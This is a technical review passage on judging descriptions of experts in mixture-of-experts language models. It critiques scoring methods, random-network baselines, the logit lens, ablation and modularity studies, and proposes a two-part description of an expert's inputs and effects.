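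Balance can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. A description with no false positives would have the same F1 score at any balance, while one with r = 0.8 and f = 0.2 would fall from 0.80 to 0.55.

Lasy and colleagues give another reason, which is that Herbst and colleagues used a more lenient scorer. They say that Herbst and colleagues' prompt allows a rough fit, whereas their own requires a match in context, not just overlap in words. This difference is the least certain, because Herbst and colleagues also tell their scorer to be strict and to check that the label fits the highlighted tokens, not just the topic. In one of their failures, the scorer rejected ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call" because the label specified verbs of achievement. Lasy and colleagues also count a rating of 2 as a yes, though their prompt defines it as a plausible but ambiguous or incomplete match.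 Running both scorers on the same descriptions and passages would show which is more lenient.

### Passages that the expert never processed

The negatives in the RouterInterp test may be unusual pieces of text, because the expert must not have received a single token in them. Lasy and colleagues do not give the length of their passages, so the size of this problem is a matter of inference. If each token reached the expert independently with a probability of 12.5 per cent, the share of passages without any such token would be:

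| Length in tokens | Share of passages the expert never processed |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.875¹⁶ = 11.8% |
| 32 | 0.875³² = 1.4% |
| 64 | 0.875⁶⁴ = 0.02% |

Routing is not independent across tokens, because neighbouring tokens often come from the same kind of text. An expert that receives mostly code may receive no tokens from long stretches of fiction, so the true shares are probably higher. But the negatives would then be unusual in another way, because they would come from kinds of text that are never routed to the expert.

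Such negatives may make the test too easy. If expert 5 handles brackets and letters in formulas, its negatives might contain no mathematics. The label "mathematical text" would then separate positives from negatives almost perfectly, even though it doesn't predict which tokens in a mathematics paper go to expert 5. RouterInterp's explainer is given tokens that have the same feature but went to other experts, while the scorer's test includes no such matched negatives.

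The highlights may also help the scorer identify positive passages without using the description. The routed tokens highlighted in a positive passage are likely to resemble each other, for instance three brackets and an equals sign, while the tokens highlighted in a negative passage are random. A scorer could therefore do better than chance by choosing passages whose highlights look coherent. A researcher can check for this by giving the scorer a different expert's description. If the F1 score on expert 5's passages is still well above 0.26, part of the original score didn't come from the description.

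Recall has a similar weakness, because one matching token is enough for a yes. In a 32-token positive, the expert would have received about four tokens on average. If a description fits a share q of the expert's tokens, and the four are independent, the chance that it fits at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q)⁴

A recall of 0.64 would then require q to be only between a fifth and a quarter. The description might fit the bracket in a passage but not the comma, the surname or the "the" that also went to expert 5. Recall by passage overstates the share of tokens that a description covers whenever passages contain several routed tokens.

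For expert 5, the researcher could avoid these problems by testing one token at a time:

1. Draw tokens at random from held-out text, without regard to their routing. About one in eight will have gone to the expert.
2. Highlight only that token in each passage, and ask the scorer whether it fits the description.
3. Repeat the test on closing brackets alone, some of which went to expert 5 and some elsewhere.
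4. Repeat both tests on a different collection of text.

The random tokens measure the description's precision and recall for everything the expert receives. The brackets test whether the description predicts routing better than the token's identity alone. If it does well on the random tokens but no better than chance on the brackets, she has described which words tend to reach expert 5, but not why one of two identical tokens goes there and the other doesn't.

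Even an accurate prediction doesn't prove that the named property governs the routing. If closing brackets nearly always occur with deep nesting in ordinary papers, testing on held-out papers can't show which of the two affects the routing. A researcher would have to change one and keep the other, for example by rewriting a nested formula so that the same bracket closes a simple one. If the bracket then goes to a different expert, its depth probably mattered, though she should also check that other rewrites don't have the same effect.

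### Checking the scorer against people

A test scored by a language model is useful only if the model applies the description as a reader would. Lasy and colleagues gave the scoring model's task to people, using 150 passages from 25 experts in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Two people labelled each passage independently and agreed on 81 per cent of them, while people and the scoring model agreed on 86 per cent.

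Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since two raters who both answer no most of the time will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.49 between the people and 0.60 between people and the scorer. These values imply a chance agreement of a little over 60 per cent. Each kappa had an uncertainty of about 0.15, so the difference between the two could easily be due to sampling.

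The scorer therefore seems to be an acceptable substitute for a human reader, at least for this layer. But this check doesn't test whether the descriptions are correct, because people and the scorer could agree that a bracket fits the description of expert 5 even if it went to expert 2. The moderate agreement between people suggests that some descriptions are too vague to give a definite answer.

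### Descriptions of random networks

A good score is easily taken as a sign that the network has learned the concept in the description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this assumption on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of dense language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of several versions of each model:

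- the ordinary trained model
- a model in which random numbers replaced all the weights, with the same average and spread as the trained ones
- a model with random weights but the original embeddings
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a Llama model wrote a description of each. Their main test was fuzzing, which is related to detection scoring. The scorer sees passages with highlighted tokens and has to pick out the ones where the feature was active on those tokens. They measured the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly highlighted passage above an incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

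For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with random noise stayed close to 0.5. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on single-layer models had also found a clear difference. Descriptive scores can therefore separate trained from random networks in some cases, but a high score alone is not enough to show that training produced the feature.

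The control suggests why random networks do so well. In a random network, each occurrence of a word usually starts from the same embedding and passes through the same weights, so its hidden states remain similar and an autoencoder can find a feature for it. The control removes this consistency by using fresh noise for every occurrence. Language contains many recognisable units that occur rarely, and random weights apparently preserve much of that structure. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random networks strengthen it, but leave the question open.

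The features themselves were not equally complex. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

pᵥ is token v's share of the feature's total activity in its top passages. If the feature is active only on closing brackets, H is zero. If eight tokens share the activity equally, H is log 8. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so later features depended less on single tokens. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

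A readable word list can predict routing well without being evidence that the model learned to group those words. Suppose a researcher replaced the router's rows with random numbers. In an early layer, where a token's hidden state still depends mostly on the token itself, most occurrences of "invoice" would get similar scores and go to the same experts. Each expert would have a stable list of words, and that list would predict well where tokens in new text go. The hash layers that Roller and colleagues built are the extreme case, with perfectly predictable lists that training had no part in choosing. In both cases, high routing faithfulness would be genuine, since the lists would correctly describe where tokens go.

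The experiment concerns autoencoder features in dense models, so we don't yet know how random routers would score. The researcher could find out easily by randomising the weights of gpt-oss-20b, replaying the same text, and describing and scoring the experts exactly as before. An average close to 0.49 would mean that training contributes little to RouterInterp's score. A random router might even score higher, because routes that depend only on the token are easy to describe. The researcher should therefore also test both routers on tokens without their passages. If the descriptions become much less accurate for the trained router but not for the random one, the trained router uses context in a way that the random one doesn't.

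## Testing whether a description says what a node computes

The researcher's fifth premise is that knowing what reaches expert 5 tells her what it computes. This can be false even if her description predicts the expert's routing perfectly. Suppose a layer's router always sends the same tokens to experts 5, 6 and 7, with the same weights. For each token, let v be a vector that raises the score of the correct next word when the layer adds it to the hidden state.

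| Expert | Output | Effect on the correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost zero | almost none |
| 6 | v | promotes it |
| 7 | −v | suppresses it |

The assignment record has the same rows for all three experts, so their word clouds, sample passages and summaries are identical. Any description would get the same F1 score on each expert. The routed data therefore can't distinguish them, however much of it she collects. She has to examine the outputs to measure a description's functional faithfulness, which is how well it matches what a node does to its examples.

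### Reading an output as words

The logit lens translates an expert's output into words. At its last step, the model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix, W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Because each layer adds its update to the hidden state, a researcher can multiply a single expert's output v by the same matrix:

ℓ = v W_U

The result is a score for every token. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, v is (1, −2), and the columns for "}", "+" and "the" are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The scores are then 2, −1 and −2, so expert 6 promotes the closing bracket. Expert 7 returns (−1, 2), which reverses the signs, so a list of its promoted words would begin with "the" and would not show that its main effect is to suppress the bracket. If expert 5 returns a thousandth of v, its list has the same order as expert 6's, although its scores are a thousand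 times smaller. She therefore needs the sizes of the scores and the bottom of the list as well as the top.

The lens works poorly in early layers. Herbst and colleagues explain that early hidden states are still far from the output vocabulary, so multiplying them by W_U gives noisy results. Later layers transform an early update before it reaches the output, and the lens skips those layers. In one of their example prompts, the words an expert supposedly promotes after "diagnostics" are "Repeat", "ozo" and "repeat".

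The lens also covers only the position where the expert processed the token, although attention can carry the update to later positions. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of omission locality bias. It measured how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a dense model, contributed to the prediction of the next token. More than half the time, the largest contribution from the first layer came from a neuron at an earlier position. An expert in an early layer that seems to promote nonsense may therefore be contributing to the prediction of a much later word.

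### Ranking passages by the size of the output

In the ranking by output size that Herbst and colleagues use, a passage's score is the largest value on any of its tokens:

score = max over the passage's tokens of pᵢ ‖Eᵢ(h)‖

The length of the weighted output is how far the expert moves the hidden state. For the most active tokens in each passage, they also give the explainer the three words the expert promotes most, so their labels describe outputs as well as inputs. But the scorer used to compute their F1 scores was given only passages with highlighted tokens. A label such as "closes formulas by predicting closing braces" could score well because the scorer recognised formula code, even if the expert predicted something else.

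Ranking passages by output size can make a description better at explaining what an expert does but worse at predicting which tokens it receives. Suppose expert 5 receives 1,000 tokens. Its weighted output has a length of 5 for each of the 100 closing brackets and 0.1 for each of the other 900 tokens. The top passages all contain closing brackets, so the label is "closing brackets". That label covers 500 of the 590 units of output, or 85 per cent, but only 10 per cent of the tokens the router sends. A random sample would mostly show the other tokens, on which the expert does very little.

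This may partly explain why labels of this kind did worse than RouterInterp when Lasy and colleagues tested them on OLMoE, though the labels were also much shorter. To measure the effect of the ranking alone, a researcher could write two descriptions of equal length, one from random passages and one from the passages with the largest outputs, and then test how well each predicts the routing and the output on new tokens.

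The length of an expert's output vector is also an imperfect measure of its influence. In the imaginary layer, experts 6 and 7 both produce long vectors that cancel each other out.

### The roles that experts appear to have

Herbst and colleagues labelled hundreds of experts in three models and sorted the labels by role:

- Morphological experts complete words from their pieces. One in OLMoE's early layers responds to "amine" in "glutamine".
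- Syntactic experts continue grammatical patterns. One in ERNIE-4.5, a Baidu model, responds to "and" in "boots and the like" and promotes "like".
- Semantic experts work within a subject. One in OLMoE promotes "patents" and "inventor" in legal and patent documents.
- Operational experts enforce local rules of format, such as closing the braces in formula code.

Some experts had much narrower roles, such as one in Qwen3-30B-A3B that responded to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. The roles tended to shift from word pieces in early layers to formatting in late ones. Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts perform narrow tasks, and that earlier studies were wrong to present them as specialists in broad domains or simple processors of tokens. The labels alone can't establish this, because they describe only the passages that produced each expert's largest outputs.

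### Comparing received tokens with promoted tokens

The same study therefore includes a measure that doesn't depend on labels. It sorts the vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar columns in W_U, then compares an expert with the average of its layer. Let P(c) be the share of the expert's tokens that belong to cluster c, Q(c) the average share over all experts in the layer, and M(c) the midpoint of P(c) and Q(c). The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

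S = ½ Σ P(c) log₂(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂(Q(c)/M(c))

S is 0 if the expert's mix of clusters matches the layer's and 1 if the two share no clusters. If there were only two clusters, brackets and everything else, and brackets made up half of the expert's tokens but a tenth of the layer's, S would be about 0.15. Herbst and colleagues subtract the score that an expert with randomly drawn tokens would get, because small samples differ from the average by chance.

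They calculate the score once for the tokens an expert receives and once for those it promotes according to the logit lens. For three OLMoE experts, with 5,000 clusters, they found:

| Expert | Tokens with the largest outputs | Promoted tokens | Score, received | Score, promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, number 17 | Letters and symbols in formula code | Closing braces | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, number 59 | Connecting words such as "and" and "into" | Terms from role-playing games, such as "raid" | 0.102 | 0.417 |
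| Layer 9, number 60 | Fragments of names, many of them Asian or African | Fragments with similar spelling | 0.176 | 0.130 |

Expert 59 is a real example of the fifth premise failing for a word list. Its most frequent words would suggest general prose, but it promotes vocabulary from games. The tokens expert 60 receives are more distinctive than the ones it promotes.

However, the score for received tokens ignores context. It treats "and" the same way in a game guide as in a novel, so a low score doesn't mean that the router sends expert 59 a general mix of text. In the passages, the words with large outputs often come just before game terms, which suggests that the mix isn't general. Using full passages instead of single words might have revealed the subject.

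In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that experts perform narrow tasks, since an expert for a broad domain should already score high with 10 clusters. But their example from the 10 clusters consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth" rather than text from one domain. In the examples they print, subjects such as economics and software first appear with 1,000 clusters, so an expert for economics could also score low with 10. The relevant comparison is therefore between 1,000 and 5,000 clusters, where the score rises from 0.29 to 0.35 for the brace expert and from 0.33 to 0.42 for the game expert. These increases are weaker evidence that experts' tasks are narrower than subjects.

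The measure also doesn't depend on the size of the output. In the imaginary layer, expert 5 would get the same score as expert 6, although expert 5 does almost nothing.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* compares inputs and outputs more directly, in a model where each expert responds to one direction in the hidden state and writes along another. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.157, and 62.3 per cent of the pairs were nearly perpendicular. The paper concludes that experts read one concept and write a different one. But two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions usually have a cosine of only a few hundredths, so nearly perpendicular pairs are unremarkable. The direction that represents a word in the input may also differ from the one that promotes it in the output.

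### Probing the neurons inside experts

An expert's output is a combination of the activities of its neurons. In the models that Herbst and colleagues studied, the expert computes:

a = swish(W_gate h) × (W_up h)

E(h) = W_down a

Each number in *a* is the activity of one neuron. The multiplication in the first line is number by number, and swish is a smooth function that keeps large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Herbst and colleagues argue that the whole expert would be easier to describe if each neuron responded to a single concept.

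They tested this in 12 models by probing for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code:

1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without it.
2. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it.
3. Find the neurons whose average activity differs most between the two groups.
4. Train a simple classifier on the best neuron, then on the best 2, 4 and so on up to 64.
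5. Test it on a quarter of the tokens, and report the best result from any layer and, in a mixture of experts, from any expert.

A single neuron was often nearly enough in an expert but not in a dense network. OLMoE did better than a related dense model that uses seven times as many parameters per token. The results were best in models that use a small share of their experts for each token.

The comparison favours mixtures of experts because they have more nodes to test, each on fewer tokens. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive only about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving 78 for the test. The model has 6,144 experts, so the best score may be high by luck unless the researchers choose the expert on separate data. A dense model has only one feed-forward block per layer, which can be tested on 1,250 tokens.

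The filtering can also unbalance the numbers of tokens with and without the concept. If 90 per cent of an expert's remaining tokens have the concept, a classifier that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 0.95. A high score would then be due mostly to the router's selection of tokens, although the test attributes it to the neuron. Both problems tend to be worse when each expert receives fewer tokens, so they could also produce part of the trend across models. A fairer test would choose the expert using one set of tokens, test it on another, and give a dense network the same filtered tokens.

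Even if every neuron represented only one concept, an expert might still represent many. Each OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, so some could represent brackets, others surnames and others days of the week.

### The trigger and target test

Herbst and colleagues tested whether their labels describe effects on the model's predictions. They picked 10 random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. For each expert, a language model used the label to write 20 test cases, which the researchers checked by hand. Each case has a trigger, where the expert should be active, and a target, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

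They then ran the model and estimated each expert's direct contribution to the target's score. The method is similar to the logit lens, but it also approximates the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the hidden state. It treats the scale as fixed, so the contributions of different experts add up:

contribution to target t = normalised(v) · (column of W_U for t)

In most cases, the labelled expert made the largest contribution in its layer or was among the top eight. The router did not select it in 80 per cent of the control cases, which were written for other experts.

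Both figures need a baseline. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts per token, and the other 56 contribute exactly zero, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is among the top eight. Ranking first is stronger evidence, because an expert picked at random from the eight would rank first only one time in eight. The average expert is not selected for 87.5 per cent of tokens, so 80 per cent on the controls is roughly what chance would produce. The router did consistently select the experts on the cases written for them, which is the useful evidence.

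A positive contribution to the target may also leave the prediction unchanged. If an expert raises the scores of "room", "house" and every other word equally, the probabilities stay the same. She should therefore compare the target's score with those of other plausible words.

The test's main limitation is that it doesn't remove the expert. It estimates the expert's direct, linear contribution during a normal run and leaves out whatever later layers do with the expert's output, so it can't establish that the model would predict "room" less confidently without the expert.

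### Removing experts

Ablation tests this by running the model again without the expert:

effect of removal = loss without the expert − loss with it

In the imaginary layer, removing expert 5 changes almost nothing, removing expert 6 raises the loss, and removing expert 7 lowers it. These effects distinguish the three experts, even though their word clouds are identical. Yet removing experts 6 and 7 together has no effect. If two experts perform the same function, removing either one may do little harm, so a small effect doesn't prove that an expert has no function.

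Researchers remove an expert in two ways. They can replace its output with zero, which measures what the model loses if nothing takes the expert's place. They can also block the expert in the router, which then selects the next-best one, so the result includes the replacement's effect.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* applies the second method to experts labelled by the words they promote. Blocking one labelled with words about time reduced the probability of such words by about a third, and blocking one for places reduced the probability of place words by 23 per cent. Blocking an equal number of random experts had no effect. But blocking the experts for numbers and for linking words such as "Moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Testing an expert's function therefore requires text that the router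 sends to it. The model has fewer than 100 million parameters, and its experts are much simpler than ordinary ones, so these results are mainly evidence that such labels can be right.

Removing ordinary experts often raises the loss only slightly. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed the most heavily weighted experts in OLMoE one after another and measured the average change in loss at 500 positions. In five early and middle layers, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083, equivalent to a drop of about 8 per cent in the probability of the correct token. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to a drop of about 35 per cent in that probability.

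Layer 9, one of the five layers, was also in the trigger test. An expert there may make the largest direct contribution to a word even though the model usually works without it. An average over ordinary text can also hide rare but important cases. For example, an expert for brackets matters only where there are brackets.

Engmann and colleagues also tested whether summary statistics predict how much removing an expert changes the loss. At each of 200 positions, they removed the active expert with the highest value of a statistic, then the one with the lowest, and compared the changes in loss. They tried four statistics, including how often the router selects an expert and the average size of its activity, in five layers of each of three models. They found no reliable difference in any of the 60 combinations, but the tests were too imprecise to rule out small effects.

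This result casts doubt on inferring an expert's importance from its average activity, but it doesn't refute the ranking of tokens by the size of one expert's output, because Engmann and colleagues compared different experts on the same token. A researcher could test the ranking by removing expert 5 on tokens where its output is large and, separately, on tokens where it is small, then checking whether the loss rises more in the first case.

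### Whether a removal affects only the named subject

A label such as "the Spanish experts" implies that removing them would harm Spanish much more than anything else. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested six such labels on Command A+, an open Cohere model with 218 billion parameters. For each kind of text, they selected the 16 experts whose use was highest relative to a baseline, and fixed their hypotheses before removing anything. A family of experts passed if it met two conditions:

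1. Removing it harmed its own kind of text clearly more than removing 16 random experts did.
2. The largest harm to any comparable kind of text was at most a third of the harm to its own.

The table shows the increase in loss, which for languages was measured on a separate collection of Wikipedia articles. The threshold for random experts is their average effect plus two standard deviations.

| Family | Own text | Random threshold | Largest effect elsewhere |
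|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics passed the test on these figures, Spanish by only 0.002. Once Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error, only Arabic passed. The other labels still had some basis, since five of the six families mattered for their own text. But the Spanish experts also mattered for Arabic, so the label "Spanish" left out part of what they do.

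The results also depended on the measure used. Removing the code experts made the model much worse at predicting the text of programming problems, but it still solved the same share of 60 problems. Removing the mathematics experts lowered accuracy on general reasoning questions almost as much as on mathematics, although these samples were also small.

The families appear to use the same expert numbers in every layer, since the Spanish and Arabic families share numbers 30 and 86. If those numbers are arbitrary, as in other mixtures trained as a whole, each family combines unrelated experts from different layers, which could make real specialists look less selective. Repeating the test with experts chosen separately in each layer would show how much this affects the results.

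Even experts chosen for a single fact are not always essential to it. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes a way to locate such experts using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Removing the located experts caused many more wrong answers than removing random ones. But even with them removed, GLM-4.5-Air answered only 69 of 381 questions wrongly in every language.

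### One expert can treat its inputs differently

So far, a description of an expert's function has assumed that it does one thing. But an expert that receives both brackets and surnames may use different neurons for each. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied this in six models. They measured a neuron's importance for a kind of text by combining the routing weight with the size of the neuron's output, much as Herbst and colleagues did for a whole expert when they scored its passages:

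importance = √(Σ (p a)²) · ‖w‖

Here a is the neuron's activity on a token, p is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, and w is the column of W_down that turns the activity into output. The sum runs over all tokens of that kind of text.

They listed the most important 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for nine groups of text, including code, medicine and mathematics. Lists from different samples of the same group overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, while lists from different groups overlapped by 15 to 24 per cent.

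Routing could produce part of this difference, because the groups use different experts. To find out how much, Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap they would expect if only the routing differed. In that case, each expert's neurons would have the same order of importance for every kind of text. If expert 5 had 30 neurons on the list for mathematics and 20 on the list for code, all 20 would be among the 30. The expected overlap for OLMoE was 39.9 per cent, but the actual overlap was 23.7 per cent, so the experts evidently use partly different neurons for different kinds of text.

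Differences in vocabulary don't explain most of this. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the few tokens that occur in all the groups, the gap between same-group and different-group overlap was still 74 to 91 per cent of its original size. An expert may process the same word differently in a medical text and in a program, so a single account of how it processes that word would be incomplete.

The study also provides some support for the fifth premise. Experts with an unusually large share of the neurons specific to one group tended to receive more of that group's tokens, with a median correlation between 0.37 and 0.67 depending on the model. Part of this correlation arises because a neuron's importance grows with the number of tokens its expert receives. After correcting for that number, Zhou and colleagues still found correlations of 0.16 to 0.38. The tokens an expert receives are therefore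 weak evidence of what its neurons do.

Without the top 10 per cent of neurons for code, none of the six models solved any problems on HumanEval, a standard programming test. Removing a random 10 per cent of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points on any task. But Zhou and colleagues tested each removal only on tasks from the matching group. Some of the code neurons may be important for all text, and random neurons are usually less active, so removing an equal number disturbs the model less. Testing the models without their code neurons on medicine and Chinese would show how specific those neurons are.

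Accuracy alone can mislead. Removing neurons for medical multiple-choice questions from an older Qwen model raised its score on a medical test from 14.6 to 46.4 per cent. The original model had answered "maybe" to nearly every question, while the altered model mostly answered "yes" or "no".

### A description in two parts

Since inputs and effects can differ, a researcher can describe them separately. Arora and colleagues do this for neurons in dense models. Their system, ADAG, calculates two profiles for each neuron on a given text:

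input profile: (token's embedding) · (gradient of the neuron's activity with respect to the embedding)

output profile: (neuron's activity) × (gradient of a candidate next word's score with respect to the activity)

The first estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activity. The second estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate word's score. Because the second follows the neuron's effect through later layers and positions, it avoids the locality bias of the logit lens, but it still estimates the effect rather than measuring it by ablation.

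ADAG groups neurons only if both profiles are similar. If A is the similarity of two neurons' inputs and B the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is 2AB / (A + B). Arora and colleagues often found neurons with similar inputs and opposite effects, as with experts 6 and 7. For such a pair, B is zero, so the combined similarity is zero no matter how similar the inputs are.

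A language model then writes one description of each group's inputs and another of its effects. A second model uses each description to predict the profile, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the average score was 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for effects. A group that promotes "Austin" scored only 0.44 and 0.60. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because Arora and colleagues generated several descriptions and kept the best.

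The researcher can apply the same division to expert 5. She would write the first part from random passages and test it by predicting the routing of new tokens. For the second, she would use passages with large outputs, along with the words that the expert promotes and suppresses there. She would test this part by predicting which next words become less likely when she removes the expert. An invented result might read as follows:

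| Tokens that arrive | What the expert does to them |
|---|---|
| Closing brackets in nested formulas, a third of the total | Promotes another closing bracket. Removing the expert lowers the probability of a required bracket from 0.8 to 0.6. |
| Surnames, another third | Suppresses a repetition of the surname. Removing the expert makes repetition slightly more likely. |
| Ordinary words with no evident common subject | Produces almost no output. Removing the expert has no measurable effect. |
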